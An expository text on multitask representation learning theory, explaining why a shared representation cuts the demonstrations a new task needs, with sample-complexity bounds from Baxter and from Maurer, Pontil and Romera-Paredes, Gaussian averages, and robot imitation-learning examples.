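# Why a representation shared across many tasks reduces the demonstrations a new task needs, and the bounds of Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes

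## What does it mean to share a representation across tasks?

Multitask representation learning is a machine learning method for handling many related tasks with one shared description of the input. The learner uses the same function for every task to turn each input into a short list of numbers, called the representation. Each task then gets its own small predictor that works from those numbers. When a new task arrives, the learner keeps the shared function and fits only another small predictor, which should need few examples. Theorists try to work out how few, and how much data from earlier tasks the learner needs to find a suitable representation.

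Household robots are a good example. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 365 everyday kitchen tasks, from toasting bread to storing leftovers. People steered a simulated robot through 300 of these tasks 100 times each, producing 30,000 recordings. The researchers then took 16 tasks that do not occur in those recordings and trained on 50, 150 or 500 new recordings of each. In *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos*, Yan, Tu and colleagues (2026) teach a real robot a new task from five recordings of a person doing it, and say that hundreds or even thousands are usually needed per task. Their robot starts from a model trained on 100 hours of people going about ordinary activities. Their system has the same aim as the method in this section but does not follow it exactly, because they also adjust the model for each new task and pull the robot's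 movements towards the closest recording.

Such a recording is a demonstration: a recorded run of an expert doing a task, which serves as training data.

### Tasks, risk and sample complexity

In the theory, a task is a probability distribution μ over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the corresponding output. For the robot, x is what the cameras and joint sensors record at one moment, and y is the movement the expert makes at that moment. The learner doesn't know μ and sees only random examples drawn from it. Unlike the everyday notion of a task, this definition includes no goal, so two people who load a dishwasher in different orders are performing different tasks, even if the dishwasher ends up equally full.

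A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake: ℓ(y′, y) is the cost of predicting y′ when the right output was y. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, keep the loss between 0 and 1 and require that it never change by more than the prediction does. The risk of a predictor g on the task μ is its expected loss:

R(g) = E ℓ(g(X), Y), where (X, Y) is a random pair from μ.

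The learner cannot compute this without knowing μ, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on its n examples. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a predictor from a fixed class to minimise this average.

Ando and Zhang (2005), in *A Framework for Learning Predictive Structures from Multiple Tasks and Unlabeled Data*, describe a trade-off in the size of the class. A few examples are enough to find nearly the best member of a small class, so the estimation error is low. But even the best member may perform poorly, and that shortfall is the approximation error.

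Most of the theory concerns the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the learned predictor minus the lowest expected loss available within the class. This leaves out the approximation error, so a robot with zero excess risk may still drop every plate if no predictor in the class is good enough for the task. Maurer and colleagues deliberately call it a "hope" rather than an "assumption" that their classes contain something good, because their theorems hold either way.

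Sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices to bring the excess risk below a chosen level with a chosen probability, say 95%. The probability is needed because any learner can draw unrepresentative examples. A robot "needs fewer demonstrations" of a new task when the sample complexity of that task has gone down.

### One representation, many heads

The predictors in this theory have two parts. A representation h turns the input into K numbers, and a head f turns those K numbers into a prediction:

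g(x) = f(h(x)), or g = f∘h for short.

The representation h comes from a class 𝓗 and the head f from a class 𝓕. In the simplest version, both are linear: h multiplies an input of d numbers by a K × d matrix, and f takes a weighted sum of the K numbers that result. In a deep network, h can be every layer except the last, and f the last layer. Maurer and colleagues allow much more general classes, but they require the heads to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the K numbers can cause only a proportionately small change in the prediction. Nobody has to specify in advance what the K numbers represent. One might turn out to track the distance between the gripper and the nearest handle, if that helps with enough tasks.

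Suppose now that there are T source tasks, the tasks whose data the learner uses to find the representation, with n examples of each. Write (xₜᵢ, yₜᵢ) for example i of task t. The learner solves one joint problem:

minimise (1/nT) Σₜ Σᵢ ℓ(fₜ(h(xₜᵢ)), yₜᵢ) over one h in 𝓗 and a head fₜ in 𝓕 for each task t.

The head fₜ affects only the errors on task t, while h affects the errors on all nT examples. If h could differ from task to task, the sum would split into T separate problems, and each task would be learned alone. Sharing a representation therefore means only that h must be the same in every term. In the kitchen simulation, T would be 300 and n would be the number of moments in 100 demonstrations.

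The theory describes how good a solution to this problem is, assuming one has been found. It does not cover how to find one, which is hard when the model is a neural network.

### The same tasks or a new one

In the multitask setting, the learner has to perform the source tasks themselves, so it keeps the representation and all T heads. Its performance is measured by the risk averaged over the T tasks. The excess risk is the difference between this average and the lowest average achievable with a single h in 𝓗 and T heads in 𝓕.

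*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives an early example of a shared representation. A small neural network received one row of 32 pixels from an image of a simulated road and had to predict the steering direction. Caruana added eight more outputs, including the position of the road's left edge and the brightness of its surface, and all nine outputs used the same hidden layer of 16 units. The steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. Both networks saw the same images, so the improvement came from the extra labels. The network got no better, however, at judging the brightness of the ground beside the road.

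The robot is in the transfer setting, which is harder. It must do well on a new task that contributed nothing to the joint problem. No guarantee is possible without some link between old and new tasks, and Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, supplied the link that most later work uses. He assumed that tasks are drawn at random from a probability distribution, which he called the environment. In one of his examples, handwriting, each task is to tell one character, such as "A", from every other, and the environment is a distribution over all such tasks. A processing step that undoes small rotations and shifts of the image helps with every one of them, including those the learner has not seen. Baxter insisted that improving on new tasks in this way differs from doing better on a fixed list of tasks, which he considered ordinary learning with a richer class of predictors.

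With an environment η in hand, one can define the transfer risk of a representation h by describing a test:

1. Draw a new task μ from η.
2. Draw m examples from μ.
3. Fit a head to those m examples, leaving h as it is.
4. Measure the loss on a fresh example from μ.

The transfer risk is the average result over all these random draws. The excess risk is the amount by which it exceeds the risk of using the best h in 𝓗 for the whole environment and the best head in 𝓕 for each task, chosen with full knowledge of that task. A learner can fall short of this standard because its representation is not the best one, or because m examples were too few to find the right head. Maurer and colleagues give the new task as many examples as each source task had, so m = n in their analysis. Keeping m and n separate is still useful because the practical interest is mostly in small m.

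The transfer risk is an average over tasks and, as Baxter points out, a good average still allows bad results on some of them. If the robot's average expected loss is 0.05, up to one task in ten could have an expected loss of 0.5. The definition also assumes that the source tasks and the new task are drawn independently from the same η, which is rarely how real collections of tasks are made. Nasiriany and colleagues had a language model propose kitchen activities, then chose the 16 held-out tasks to cover 16 different activities. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it is not a random draw from a distribution over chores, so a theorem about random draws applies to it only by analogy.

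### Learn the representation, freeze it, fit a head

The procedure for the transfer setting has two stages. The learner first solves the joint problem on the source data. It keeps the resulting representation, written ĥ, and has no further use for the T heads. Then it freezes ĥ, collects m examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) of the new task, and solves a much smaller problem:

minimise (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(f(ĥ(xⱼ)), yⱼ) over f in 𝓕.

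Learning the new task is then ordinary empirical risk minimisation with K numbers per input instead of d. A linear head has K weights to learn. If the camera image has a hundred thousand pixels and K is 50, the new task's demonstrations have to determine only 50 weights, because the source data have already determined the representation.

When ĥ is frozen, the examples of the new task cannot change it, so they cannot recover information that ĥ discards. If none of the source tasks depended on whether a pan is hot, the representation may not encode that fact, and no number of demonstrations of a task that does depend on it will add it. Many practical systems therefore adjust the representation slightly during the second stage, which engineers call fine-tuning, but the basic theory does not cover this adjustment.

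*Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, by Thrun, shows the two stages on a small scale. The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Thrun used a method that compares a new picture with the stored ones and gives the nearer ones more weight. Applied to the raw pictures, it was right 60.4% of the time, where guessing is right half the time. Thrun then trained a neural network on 100 pictures of each of five other objects, including a hat and a hammer, so that its outputs were close together for pictures of the same object and far apart for pictures of different objects. When the method compared these outputs instead of the raw pictures, its accuracy rose to 74.4%. With 20 training pictures, the learned representation helped less, raising accuracy from 70.5% to 81.7%, and a plain neural network trained on only those 20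 pictures did better, at 88.4%.

### Demonstrations as training data

*Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) formally applies this general setup to demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions. The expert takes action a₁ in state s₁, which leads to state s₂, where the expert takes action a₂, and so on until the run ends. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Behaviour cloning splits the demonstrations into pairs (s, a) and learns a policy by supervised prediction, with the state as the input x and the expert's action as the output y. The task μ is then the distribution of such pairs that the expert produces.

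Arora and colleagues work with a finite set of actions. Their representation turns the state into a vector, and a linear head turns the vector into one score per action and the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so it is low when that probability is high. Their tasks have the same states and actions but can differ in the expert's goal and in where each run starts. As in Baxter's work, the tasks come from an environment. The two-stage procedure is also the same. It learns ĥ from the demonstrations of T experts, then fits a head to a few demonstrations from a new expert.

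The definitions above fit demonstrations imperfectly. The numbers n and m count pairs, and one demonstration can contain hundreds of them. The definitions also assume independent examples, but neighbouring moments of the same run look much alike. Finally, the risk of a cloned policy covers only the states that the expert visits. A robot that makes a mistake may reach a state that no demonstration contains, and a low risk does not guarantee that it will act well there.

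### Where the idea came from

Caruana's networks of the 1990s shared a hidden layer across tasks to do better on a main task that was known from the start. *Learning to Learn* (1998), by Thrun and Pratt, emphasized future tasks, and much of the literature still calls the transfer setting "learning-to-learn". In 2000, Baxter formalized the idea by introducing the environment and proving the first bounds on how many tasks and examples a learner needs. Ando and Zhang used a linear map onto a few dimensions as the shared part, and let each task keep some weights on the original input so that a predictor could partly bypass the shared map. They also showed that the source tasks need not be of interest in themselves, because useful ones can be created from unlabelled data. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues returned to Baxter's question for general classes 𝓗 and 𝓕 in both settings, and proved bounds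 that do not grow with the input dimension d.

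## Why should sharing save any data?

A shared representation leaves fewer unknown numbers to estimate from the data. In the linear case we can count them, and a short probability argument then uses the count to prove a guarantee.

### Counting the unknowns

A linear predictor on d inputs has d weights, so learning T tasks separately takes Td weights. A shared linear representation is a K × d matrix, and each task's head adds K weights, for a total of dK + TK. With d = 1,000, K = 10 and T = 200, that is 12,000 weights instead of 200,000, or 60 per task instead of 1,000. A new task that reuses the representation has only 10 weights to learn.

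Without noise, each example of a linear task is one equation in that task's weights. Sixty equations leave 1,000 unknowns mostly undetermined. But 200 tasks with 60 equations each supply 12,000 equations, about as many as the shared model has unknowns. An example of one task narrows down h, and h enters the predictions for every other task. (This is only a rule of thumb, because the equations multiply unknowns by unknowns and can have several solutions.)

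The figure of 12,000 is slightly too high. One can mix the K features with any invertible K × K matrix and let every head undo the mixing, so K² of the weights are redundant. That leaves K(d + T − K) = 11,900. For K no larger than d or T, the saving over separate predictors is therefore

Td − K(d + T − K) = (d − K)(T − K),

which is 990 × 190 = 188,100 here. The saving disappears when K reaches d, because the representation then discards nothing. It also disappears when K reaches T. With ten tasks and ten features, the learner can make each feature equal to one task's entire predictor, and the requirement to share restricts nothing.

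The number of weights in a deep network is a poor guide to how many examples it needs, since a network can have far more weights than examples and still predict well. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) instead estimates the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of degrees of freedom the trained models need. On common benchmarks, the intrinsic dimension per task can be much smaller when tasks are trained together than when the same tasks are trained separately. These estimates are upper bounds, so the true values could be lower.

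### A guarantee for finite classes

To find out how many examples are enough, suppose that 𝓗 and 𝓕 are finite, with |𝓗| and |𝓕| members, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Assuming finiteness is reasonable because a computer stores each weight with limited precision.

Start with one representation h and heads f₁, …, f_T, fixed before any data arrive. Their losses on the source examples are nT independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N such numbers can stray from its expected value:

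P(|average − expected value| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−2Ns²).

The numbers need not share a distribution, so examples from different tasks can go into one average. With N = nT and s = ε/2, the chance that the empirical risk of this one combination differs from its true average risk by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nTε²/2).

The learner, however, chooses its combination after seeing the data, and could pick one that looks good only by luck. To rule this out, the empirical risk has to be accurate for every combination at once. There are |𝓗| choices of h and |𝓕| choices for each of the T heads, hence |𝓗|·|𝓕|ᵀ combinations. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any combination misleads the learner is at most

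2 |𝓗| |𝓕|ᵀ exp(−nTε²/2).

Requiring this to be at most δ, taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

n ≥ (2/ε²) [ ln|𝓕| + (ln|𝓗| + ln(2/δ)) / T ].

With that many examples of each task, the excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learned combination's true risk is at most ε/2 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best combination's empirical risk, which is at most ε/2 above the best combination's true risk.

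Sharing saves data because ln|𝓗| is divided by T. All T tasks use the same h, so all nT examples help to identify it, and each task needs to supply fewer of them as T grows. Each task also has its own head, which the learner must identify from that task's data alone, so adding tasks does not reduce ln|𝓕|.

For a new task, the learner has fixed ĥ before the m examples arrive, which leaves only |𝓕| candidates:

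m ≥ (2/ε²) [ ln|𝓕| + ln(2/δ) ].

This brings the learner within ε of the best head on top of ĥ. Showing that ĥ suits the new task requires a further argument about how the tasks arise.

If each weight in the linear example is stored in 8 bits, it has 256 possible values and contributes ln 256 ≈ 5.5 to the logarithm. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give the following numbers.

| | Weights per task | Examples that suffice |
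|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 1,000 | 1,110,000 |
| Each of 200 source tasks | 60 | 66,500 |
| New task, representation frozen | 10 | 11,800 |

The absolute numbers are very pessimistic because the argument allows for the worst possible distribution and adds up the probabilities of failures that largely overlap. The ratios are more useful. Sharing cuts the data required by a factor of 17 for a source task and 94 for a new one, close to what we would expect from the weights alone.

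In the linear example, the table compares sharing with a learner that has a single task and fits its 1,000 weights directly. It can do this because a linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear predictor. Setting T = 1 in the formula gives a higher baseline, ln|𝓗| + ln|𝓕|, which amounts to 10,010 weights per task in this example and would exaggerate the benefit of sharing. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) uses a sum of this form as its baseline.

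Wang and colleagues also simulated what happens when tasks arrive one after another. Their learner first tests, on a small sample, whether its current representation allows a good head for the new task. It collects more data and relearns the representation only if the test fails. Across 50 tasks with ten inputs, it learned or relearned the representation about three times when K was 3 and five times when K was 5. The remaining tasks needed only the small sample. However, the learner has to know in advance how much error is unavoidable in each task because of noise.

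### What the argument takes for granted

The guarantee only compares the learner with the best shared h. The practical case for sharing therefore assumes that one representation suits every task, which the derivation does not prove.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the source tasks. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which sharing cannot help one of the tasks. Each input is a list of d two-valued features. Only K of these features matter to any of the tasks, and the shared representation is the set of those K features. Suppose that all tasks but one depend on the same single feature, while the remaining task depends on the other K − 1. The data from the other tasks then contain no information about the features this task needs, so it requires as many examples as it would alone, even if the average over tasks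 is good.

A second premise is that the heads are much simpler than 𝓗. If 𝓗 is already simple, sharing it across tasks saves little data. In the feature-selection problem, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 54. Ten head weights of 8 bits each add 55. The total for a task learned alone is therefore about 109, and sharing can at best reduce it to 55, a saving of about half. The saving grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For linear classifiers that keep a margin between the two classes, Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed per task need not depend on d, provided the number of tasks is at least of order log d.

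A simple data distribution can have the same effect as a simple class. Maurer and colleagues point out that sharing isn't worth the extra computation if the inputs already lie in about K dimensions. So the d in the parameter count should be the number of dimensions the data occupy, which for camera images may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Finally, the source data have to be plentiful, and someone has to collect them. In the linear example, learning the 200 source tasks means fitting 12,000 weights, and each later task then needs 990 fewer. If the source tasks have no value of their own, sharing reduces the total number of weights to fit only when there are at least thirteen later tasks. Someone who wants a robot to do a single new chore, and has no recordings of other chores, is better off collecting demonstrations of that chore. Sharing makes sense when the earlier recordings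 already exist, when the earlier tasks matter too, or when many new tasks will follow.

### Choosing a hypothesis space from a family

Baxter proved a more general version of this argument in 2000, for infinite classes and for new tasks. An engineer normally fixes the hypothesis space, the class of predictors from which a learner chooses, by hand. In Baxter's model, the learner instead receives a family of hypothesis spaces, uses the source tasks to select one, and then looks for each task's predictor within it. A representation h defines the space of all predictors f∘h with f in 𝓕, so choosing h is a special case of choosing a space. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that Baxter's setting is more general than theirs.

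An infinite class has no finite size to put into the union bound, so Baxter used covering numbers. A cover at scale ε is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Two representations are close if, on average over the inputs, the largest difference in loss that any head gives between them is small. Since the distribution of the data is unknown, Baxter took the largest covering number over all distributions and called it the capacity. He showed that the capacity of all combinations of one h and T heads is at most the capacity of 𝓗 times the T-th power of the capacity of 𝓕. This bound has the same form as the product |𝓗|·|𝓕|ᵀ, with capacities in place of sizes.

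The number of examples per task in his bound never rises as tasks are added. At best it falls in proportion to 1/T, down to a floor of 16/ε² that remains however many tasks there are. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) had already described the case of a common representation in a simple form. Learning a task alone takes of order a + b examples, and learning T tasks together takes of order a + b/T examples per task, where a is the number a task needs once the representation is known and b is the additional number needed to learn the representation.

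For a neural network with W weights in the representation and K features, Baxter obtained of order

(1/ε²) [ (K + 1 + W/T) ln(1/ε) + (1/T) ln(1/δ) ]

examples per task. If the representation has no weights to learn, W = 0 and extra tasks bring essentially nothing. If the heads are fixed, only the W/T part remains and the requirement falls as 1/T. Multiplying by T shows that the total number of examples grows with TK + W, the number of weights in the whole network, much as the linear count suggested. Wang and colleagues confirm the match for linear maps: the logarithm of the capacity is at most of order dK ln(1/ε) for the representations and K ln(1/ε) for the heads.

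An upper bound alone cannot establish that more tasks reduce the data a learner needs, because the bound might be loose when T is small. Baxter therefore also proved a lower bound for networks that give yes-or-no answers. With fewer than order (1/ε²)(K + 1 + W/T) examples per task, every learning algorithm fails on some set of tasks with at least a small fixed probability. The two bounds differ only by constants and logarithmic factors, so in this case the W/T term reflects a real need for data.

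His result for new tasks is much weaker. The source tasks are themselves a sample from the environment, and a representation can suit all of them by luck, just as a predictor can fit its training examples by luck. To exclude this, one can repeat the finite-class argument with whole tasks in place of examples. Give each h a score on each task, namely the lowest risk that any head achieves with it. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then require

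T ≥ (2/ε²) [ ln|𝓗| + ln(2/δ) ].

Now the number of source tasks has to be large enough for the complexity of 𝓗, and more examples per task can't make up for having too few tasks. In the 8-bit linear example, this means 11 million source tasks. Baxter's bound has the same form, with a number of tasks proportional to W, but he could not prove that so many are necessary, and an experiment he ran with Bartlett gave him reason to doubt it. They trained a network on only 400 Japanese characters, and its features worked for about 2,600 new characters, although the features had several hundred thousand weights.

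### The logarithmic factor and the realisable case

The ln(1/ε) in Baxter's bounds comes from the covers. Covering a W-dimensional box with sides of length 1 takes about (1/ε)ᵂ cells of width ε, and the logarithm of that number is W ln(1/ε). A more accurate guarantee needs a finer cover, so the required sample size grows with ln(1/ε) as well as with 1/ε². In terms of excess risk, the part that depends on n shrinks like √(ln(n)/n) instead of √(1/n), which makes the bound about three times as large at n = 10,000. Maurer and colleagues consider this logarithmic factor an essential weakness of the method. They avoid it by using Gaussian averages, which measure a class's complexity by how well it can match random noise.

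Covering numbers do better in the realisable case, where some shared h and some heads achieve zero loss on every task. The finite-class argument shows why. The learner can now discard any combination that makes even one mistake. For a combination with average risk above ε to survive, it must have zero loss on all nT examples. Because the loss is at most 1, an example of a task produces some loss with a probability at least equal to the risk on that task. The chance of surviving is therefore at most exp(−nTε), and the union bound gives

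n ≥ (1/ε) [ ln|𝓕| + (ln|𝓗| + ln(1/δ)) / T ].

The required number of examples grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For a new task in the 8-bit example, 585 examples then suffice instead of 11,800, provided that ĥ allows a perfect head for that task. Baxter proved the corresponding result for infinite classes. He also showed that the faster rate still holds without realisability for a weaker guarantee, such as that the true risk is at most three times the empirical risk plus ε. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that, in the realisable case, excess risks of order ln(n)/n are relatively easy to obtain with covering numbers and would be harder to obtain with their own techniques.

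For demonstrations, realisability means that some policy in the class reproduces the expert's action in every state the expert visits. A scripted expert in a simulator may meet this condition. A person who picks up the same cup by the handle one day and by the rim the next does not meet it, unless the recorded state includes whatever caused the change in grip.

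## How is the complexity of a class of representations measured?

Maurer and colleagues replace covering numbers with Gaussian averages, which measure how well the functions in a class can match random noise on the observed inputs. A class that can match almost any noise can also match the chance patterns in a training sample, so a low training error is little evidence of a low error on new data.

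### Matching random noise

Take N observed inputs and a class of functions that each return one number. On these inputs, every function produces a vector a of N outputs. Let A be the set of all these vectors. Now draw N independent random signs ε₁, …, ε_N, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, or N independent standard normal numbers γ₁, …, γ_N. The Rademacher average and the Gaussian average of A are

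Rad(A) = E sup Σᵢ εᵢaᵢ and G(A) = E sup Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ,

where sup takes the largest value over all a in A, and E averages over the noise. The sum is large when the outputs have the same signs as the noise. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use the absolute value of the sum and multiply it by 2/N, but the underlying idea is the same.

Suppose there are two inputs and two functions, one always returning 1 and the other always returning −1. Then A = {(1,1), (−1,−1)}, and the best match to the signs is |ε₁ + ε₂|. This is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so Rad(A) = 1. With normal noise, γ₁ + γ₂ is normal with variance 2, and its average absolute value is 2/√π, so G(A) ≈ 1.13.

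Adding (1,−1) and (−1,1) gives the class a perfect match for every pair of signs. The best match is now |ε₁| + |ε₂| = 2, so the Rademacher average rises to 2, the maximum for functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The Gaussian average rises to 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.60. A class containing a single function has an average of 0 by either measure, because its positive and negative matches with the noise cancel on average.

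Adding the rest of the square to these four corners changes neither average, because the sum is always largest at a corner. More generally, Bartlett and Mendelson show that adding all weighted averages of a class's members does not change its complexity. An infinite class can therefore have the same complexity as a class of four functions, and no cover is necessary.

A representation returns K numbers per input, so its Gaussian average needs one noise variable for each feature k, task t and example i:

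G(𝓗(X)) = E sup Σ γₖₜᵢ hₖ(xₜᵢ), with the sup over h in 𝓗.

Here 𝓗(X) is the set of all lists of KnT feature values that the class can produce on the source inputs. The formula contains no outputs y, so for a robot the average depends on the states in the demonstrations but not on the expert's actions. For example, a class of edge detectors has a small average when the states are pictures of a blank wall.

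### From noise to generalisation

Let each function u in a class 𝓤 give the loss of one candidate predictor on an example Z, with values between 0 and 1. The danger is that some u has a low average on the n training examples but a high expected value. Bartlett and Mendelson bound the largest such gap by symmetrisation:

1. Imagine a second sample Z′₁, …, Z′ₙ of the same task. The expected loss of u equals its expected average on this second sample. The expected value of the largest gap is therefore at most E sup (1/n) Σᵢ [u(Z′ᵢ) − u(Zᵢ)].
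2. Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ have the same distribution, so exchanging them makes no difference on average. An exchange reverses the sign of one bracket. We can therefore multiply each bracket by a random sign εᵢ and leave the expected value unchanged.
3. Treat the two samples separately. Each contributes at most 1/n times the expected Rademacher average, which makes the expected gap at most (2/n) E Rad(𝓤(Z)).

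The random signs split the examples into two groups. If some predictor can do well on one group and badly on the other, then doing well on the training sample is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on new examples.

Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap rarely strays far from its expected value. McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise. In the Gaussian form that Maurer and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every u in the class satisfies

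E u(Z) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ u(Zᵢ) + (√(2π)/n) G(𝓤(Z)) + √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is about 0.04 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For T source tasks, the same argument works with nT in place of n, because each exchange takes place within a task.

Bartlett and Mendelson point out that a single draw of the signs is enough to estimate the Rademacher average accurately. But the estimate requires finding the function that best matches those signs, which is hard for the classes people care about. The bound is also vacuous if the class can produce every pattern of losses of 0 and 1 on the training examples, because then Rad(𝓤(Z)) = n/2 and the bound on the expected gap is 1.

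### Finite classes and linear maps

For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds both averages. If A contains M vectors, none longer than r, then

Rad(A) ≤ r√(2 ln M) and G(A) ≤ r√(2 ln M).

The proof uses an arbitrary λ > 0. The exponential of λ times the largest sum is at most the total of the M separate exponentials, and each has an expected value of at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average is at most (ln M)/λ + λr²/2, and setting λ = √(2 ln M)/r gives the lemma. For the two-point set above, the lemma gives a bound of 1.67, and the true values are 1 and 1.13. For the four corners, the bound is 2.35, and the true values are 2 and 1.60.

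When 𝓗 and 𝓕 are finite, each of the |𝓗|·|𝓕|ᵀ combinations produces a vector of nT losses, whose length is at most √(nT). Massart's lemma then bounds the expected gap by

2√( 2 [ ln|𝓕| + ln|𝓗|/T ] / n ).

This matches the earlier finite-class result, except that symmetrisation increases the factor in the required n from 2/ε² to 8/ε².

Linear maps show what the new measure gains. Let h consist of K weight vectors d₁, …, d_K whose squared lengths add up to at most K. Maurer and colleagues rearrange the noise sum so that each dₖ multiplies a single random vector, Σ γₖₜᵢxₜᵢ. The best choice of weights points each dₖ along its random vector, and the cross terms between different examples average to zero. The result is

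G(𝓗(X)) ≤ K √(Σₜᵢ ‖xₜᵢ‖²),

or K√(nT) for inputs of length 1. In the earlier example with d = 1,000, K = 10 and 8-bit weights, ln|𝓗| is about 55,000. If the K directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the feature vectors are no longer than √(nT), and Massart's lemma gives about 333√(nT). The direct calculation gives 10√(nT). Since the error falls with the square root of the number of examples, this part of the bound needs about 1,100 times fewer of them. Massart's lemma charges for each of the 10,000 weights, although most changes to the weights barely alter the features.

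The input dimension d does not appear in the linear bound, but it can still affect the bound through the input lengths ‖x‖. If every coordinate of x is about 1 in size, then ‖x‖ is about √d.

Both bounds grow like √(nT), as is typical. For one fixed function with bounded outputs, the noise sum has nT independent terms that largely cancel, so it is usually of order √(nT). Choosing the best function after seeing the noise multiplies this by a factor that reflects the richness of the class, such as √(2 ln M) or K. If that factor stays fixed as data accumulate, dividing by nT gives a quantity of order 1/√(nT). With K = 10, n = 60, T = 200 and inputs of length 1, G(𝓗(X))/(nT) is at most 0.091. Raising T to 20,000 lowers this bound to 0.0091, with still only 60 examples per task. If a class can match every sequence of signs, its Rademacher average grows like nT, so dividing by nT does not make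 it shrink as data accumulate.

### Contraction and Slepian's lemma

The learner's error depends on losses, while G(𝓗(X)) describes features. Between them lie the heads and the loss function. The contraction lemma handles any fixed map φ. If φ never increases a distance by more than a factor L (its Lipschitz constant), then

G(φ(A)) ≤ L·G(A).

The loss never changes by more than the prediction does, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. The Gaussian average of the losses is therefore at most that of the predictions, and the bound does not depend on the outputs y. Similarly, applying a nonlinear function to each of the K linear features multiplies the linear bound by that function's Lipschitz constant. The common choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1, so the bound does not change.

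The contraction lemma follows from a comparison of two families of mean-zero normal random variables, Ω and Ξ, with the same index set. If the variance of Ωₛ − Ωₛ′ is no larger than that of Ξₛ − Ξₛ′ for every pair of indices s and s′, then E sup Ω ≤ E sup Ξ. Maurer and colleagues call this Slepian's lemma, while Diaconu (2025), in *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes*, calls it the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. To get the contraction lemma, let Ω be the noise sums for φ(A) and Ξ be L times the noise sums for A. The variance condition holds because the variance of a difference between two noise sums is a squared distance, and φ stretches no distance by more than L.

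Normal noise is essential here because it has no preferred direction, so the Gaussian average depends only on the distances between points. Random signs do have preferred directions, so rotating a set can change its Rademacher average. For example, rotating {(1,1), (−1,−1)} by 45 degrees gives {(√2,0), (−√2,0)}. This leaves the distance between the points at 2√2 and the Gaussian average at 1.13, but raises the Rademacher average from 1 to 1.41. In higher dimensions a rotation can increase it by an arbitrarily large factor. Contraction does hold for Rademacher averages when φ acts on each coordinate separately, which is enough to remove a loss function.

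### A chain rule for heads and representations

The contraction lemma assumes that φ is fixed before the noise arrives. The heads are not fixed, because the learner chooses them from the same data as the representation. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, proved a bound for this case. Let A be a set of vectors and 𝓕 a class of maps on A, all with Lipschitz constant at most L. Then, for any a₀ in A,

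G(𝓕(A)) ≤ c₁ L G(A) + c₂ D(A) Q + G(𝓕(a₀)).

- **L·G(A)** is the complexity that comes from the representations. The heads affect it only through L, the most by which any head can magnify a difference between features.
- **D(A)·Q** is the cost of choosing a head. D(A) is the largest distance between two vectors in A, and Q measures how much choice 𝓕 offers.
- **G(𝓕(a₀))** is the ability of the heads to match noise when the representation is fixed. It vanishes if a₀ = 0 and every head maps 0 to 0, which Maurer and colleagues assume to simplify their theorem.

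The numbers c₁ and c₂ are universal constants, the same for every A and 𝓕.

For a task with n examples, let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) and v′ = (v′₁, …, v′ₙ) be two possible lists of features, where each vᵢ contains K numbers. Then

Q = sup (1/‖v − v′‖) E sup Σᵢ γᵢ [ f(vᵢ) − f(v′ᵢ) ],

where the outer sup is over all pairs v ≠ v′ and the inner one over f in 𝓕. If 𝓕 contains only one head, then Q = 0 however steep that head is, because there is nothing to choose. For a finite class, Maurer shows that Q is at most L√(2 ln|𝓕|).

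The transfer setting uses a similar quantity:

Q′ = sup (1/‖v‖) E sup Σᵢ γᵢ f(vᵢ), with the outer sup over v ≠ 0.

The heads' Gaussian average on any fixed list of features v is therefore at most Q′‖v‖. For linear heads whose weight vectors have length at most B, Q equals Q′, and L, Q and Q′ are all at most B, so none of them grows with n.

Heads have to be simple as well as smooth to keep Q small. Suppose 𝓕 contains every function with Lipschitz constant L, and n pairs (vᵢ, v′ᵢ) lie far apart from each other, with the same small distance between the two members of each pair. Some head then rises across each pair where γᵢ is positive and falls where it is negative, so Q is at least about 0.8 L√n. The bound's term for choosing a head, even after division by n, then no longer shrinks as n grows. *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023) gives a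 more careful bound that does shrink for bounded classes of this kind, but only like n^(−1/K) when K is above 2. With K = 10, halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples.

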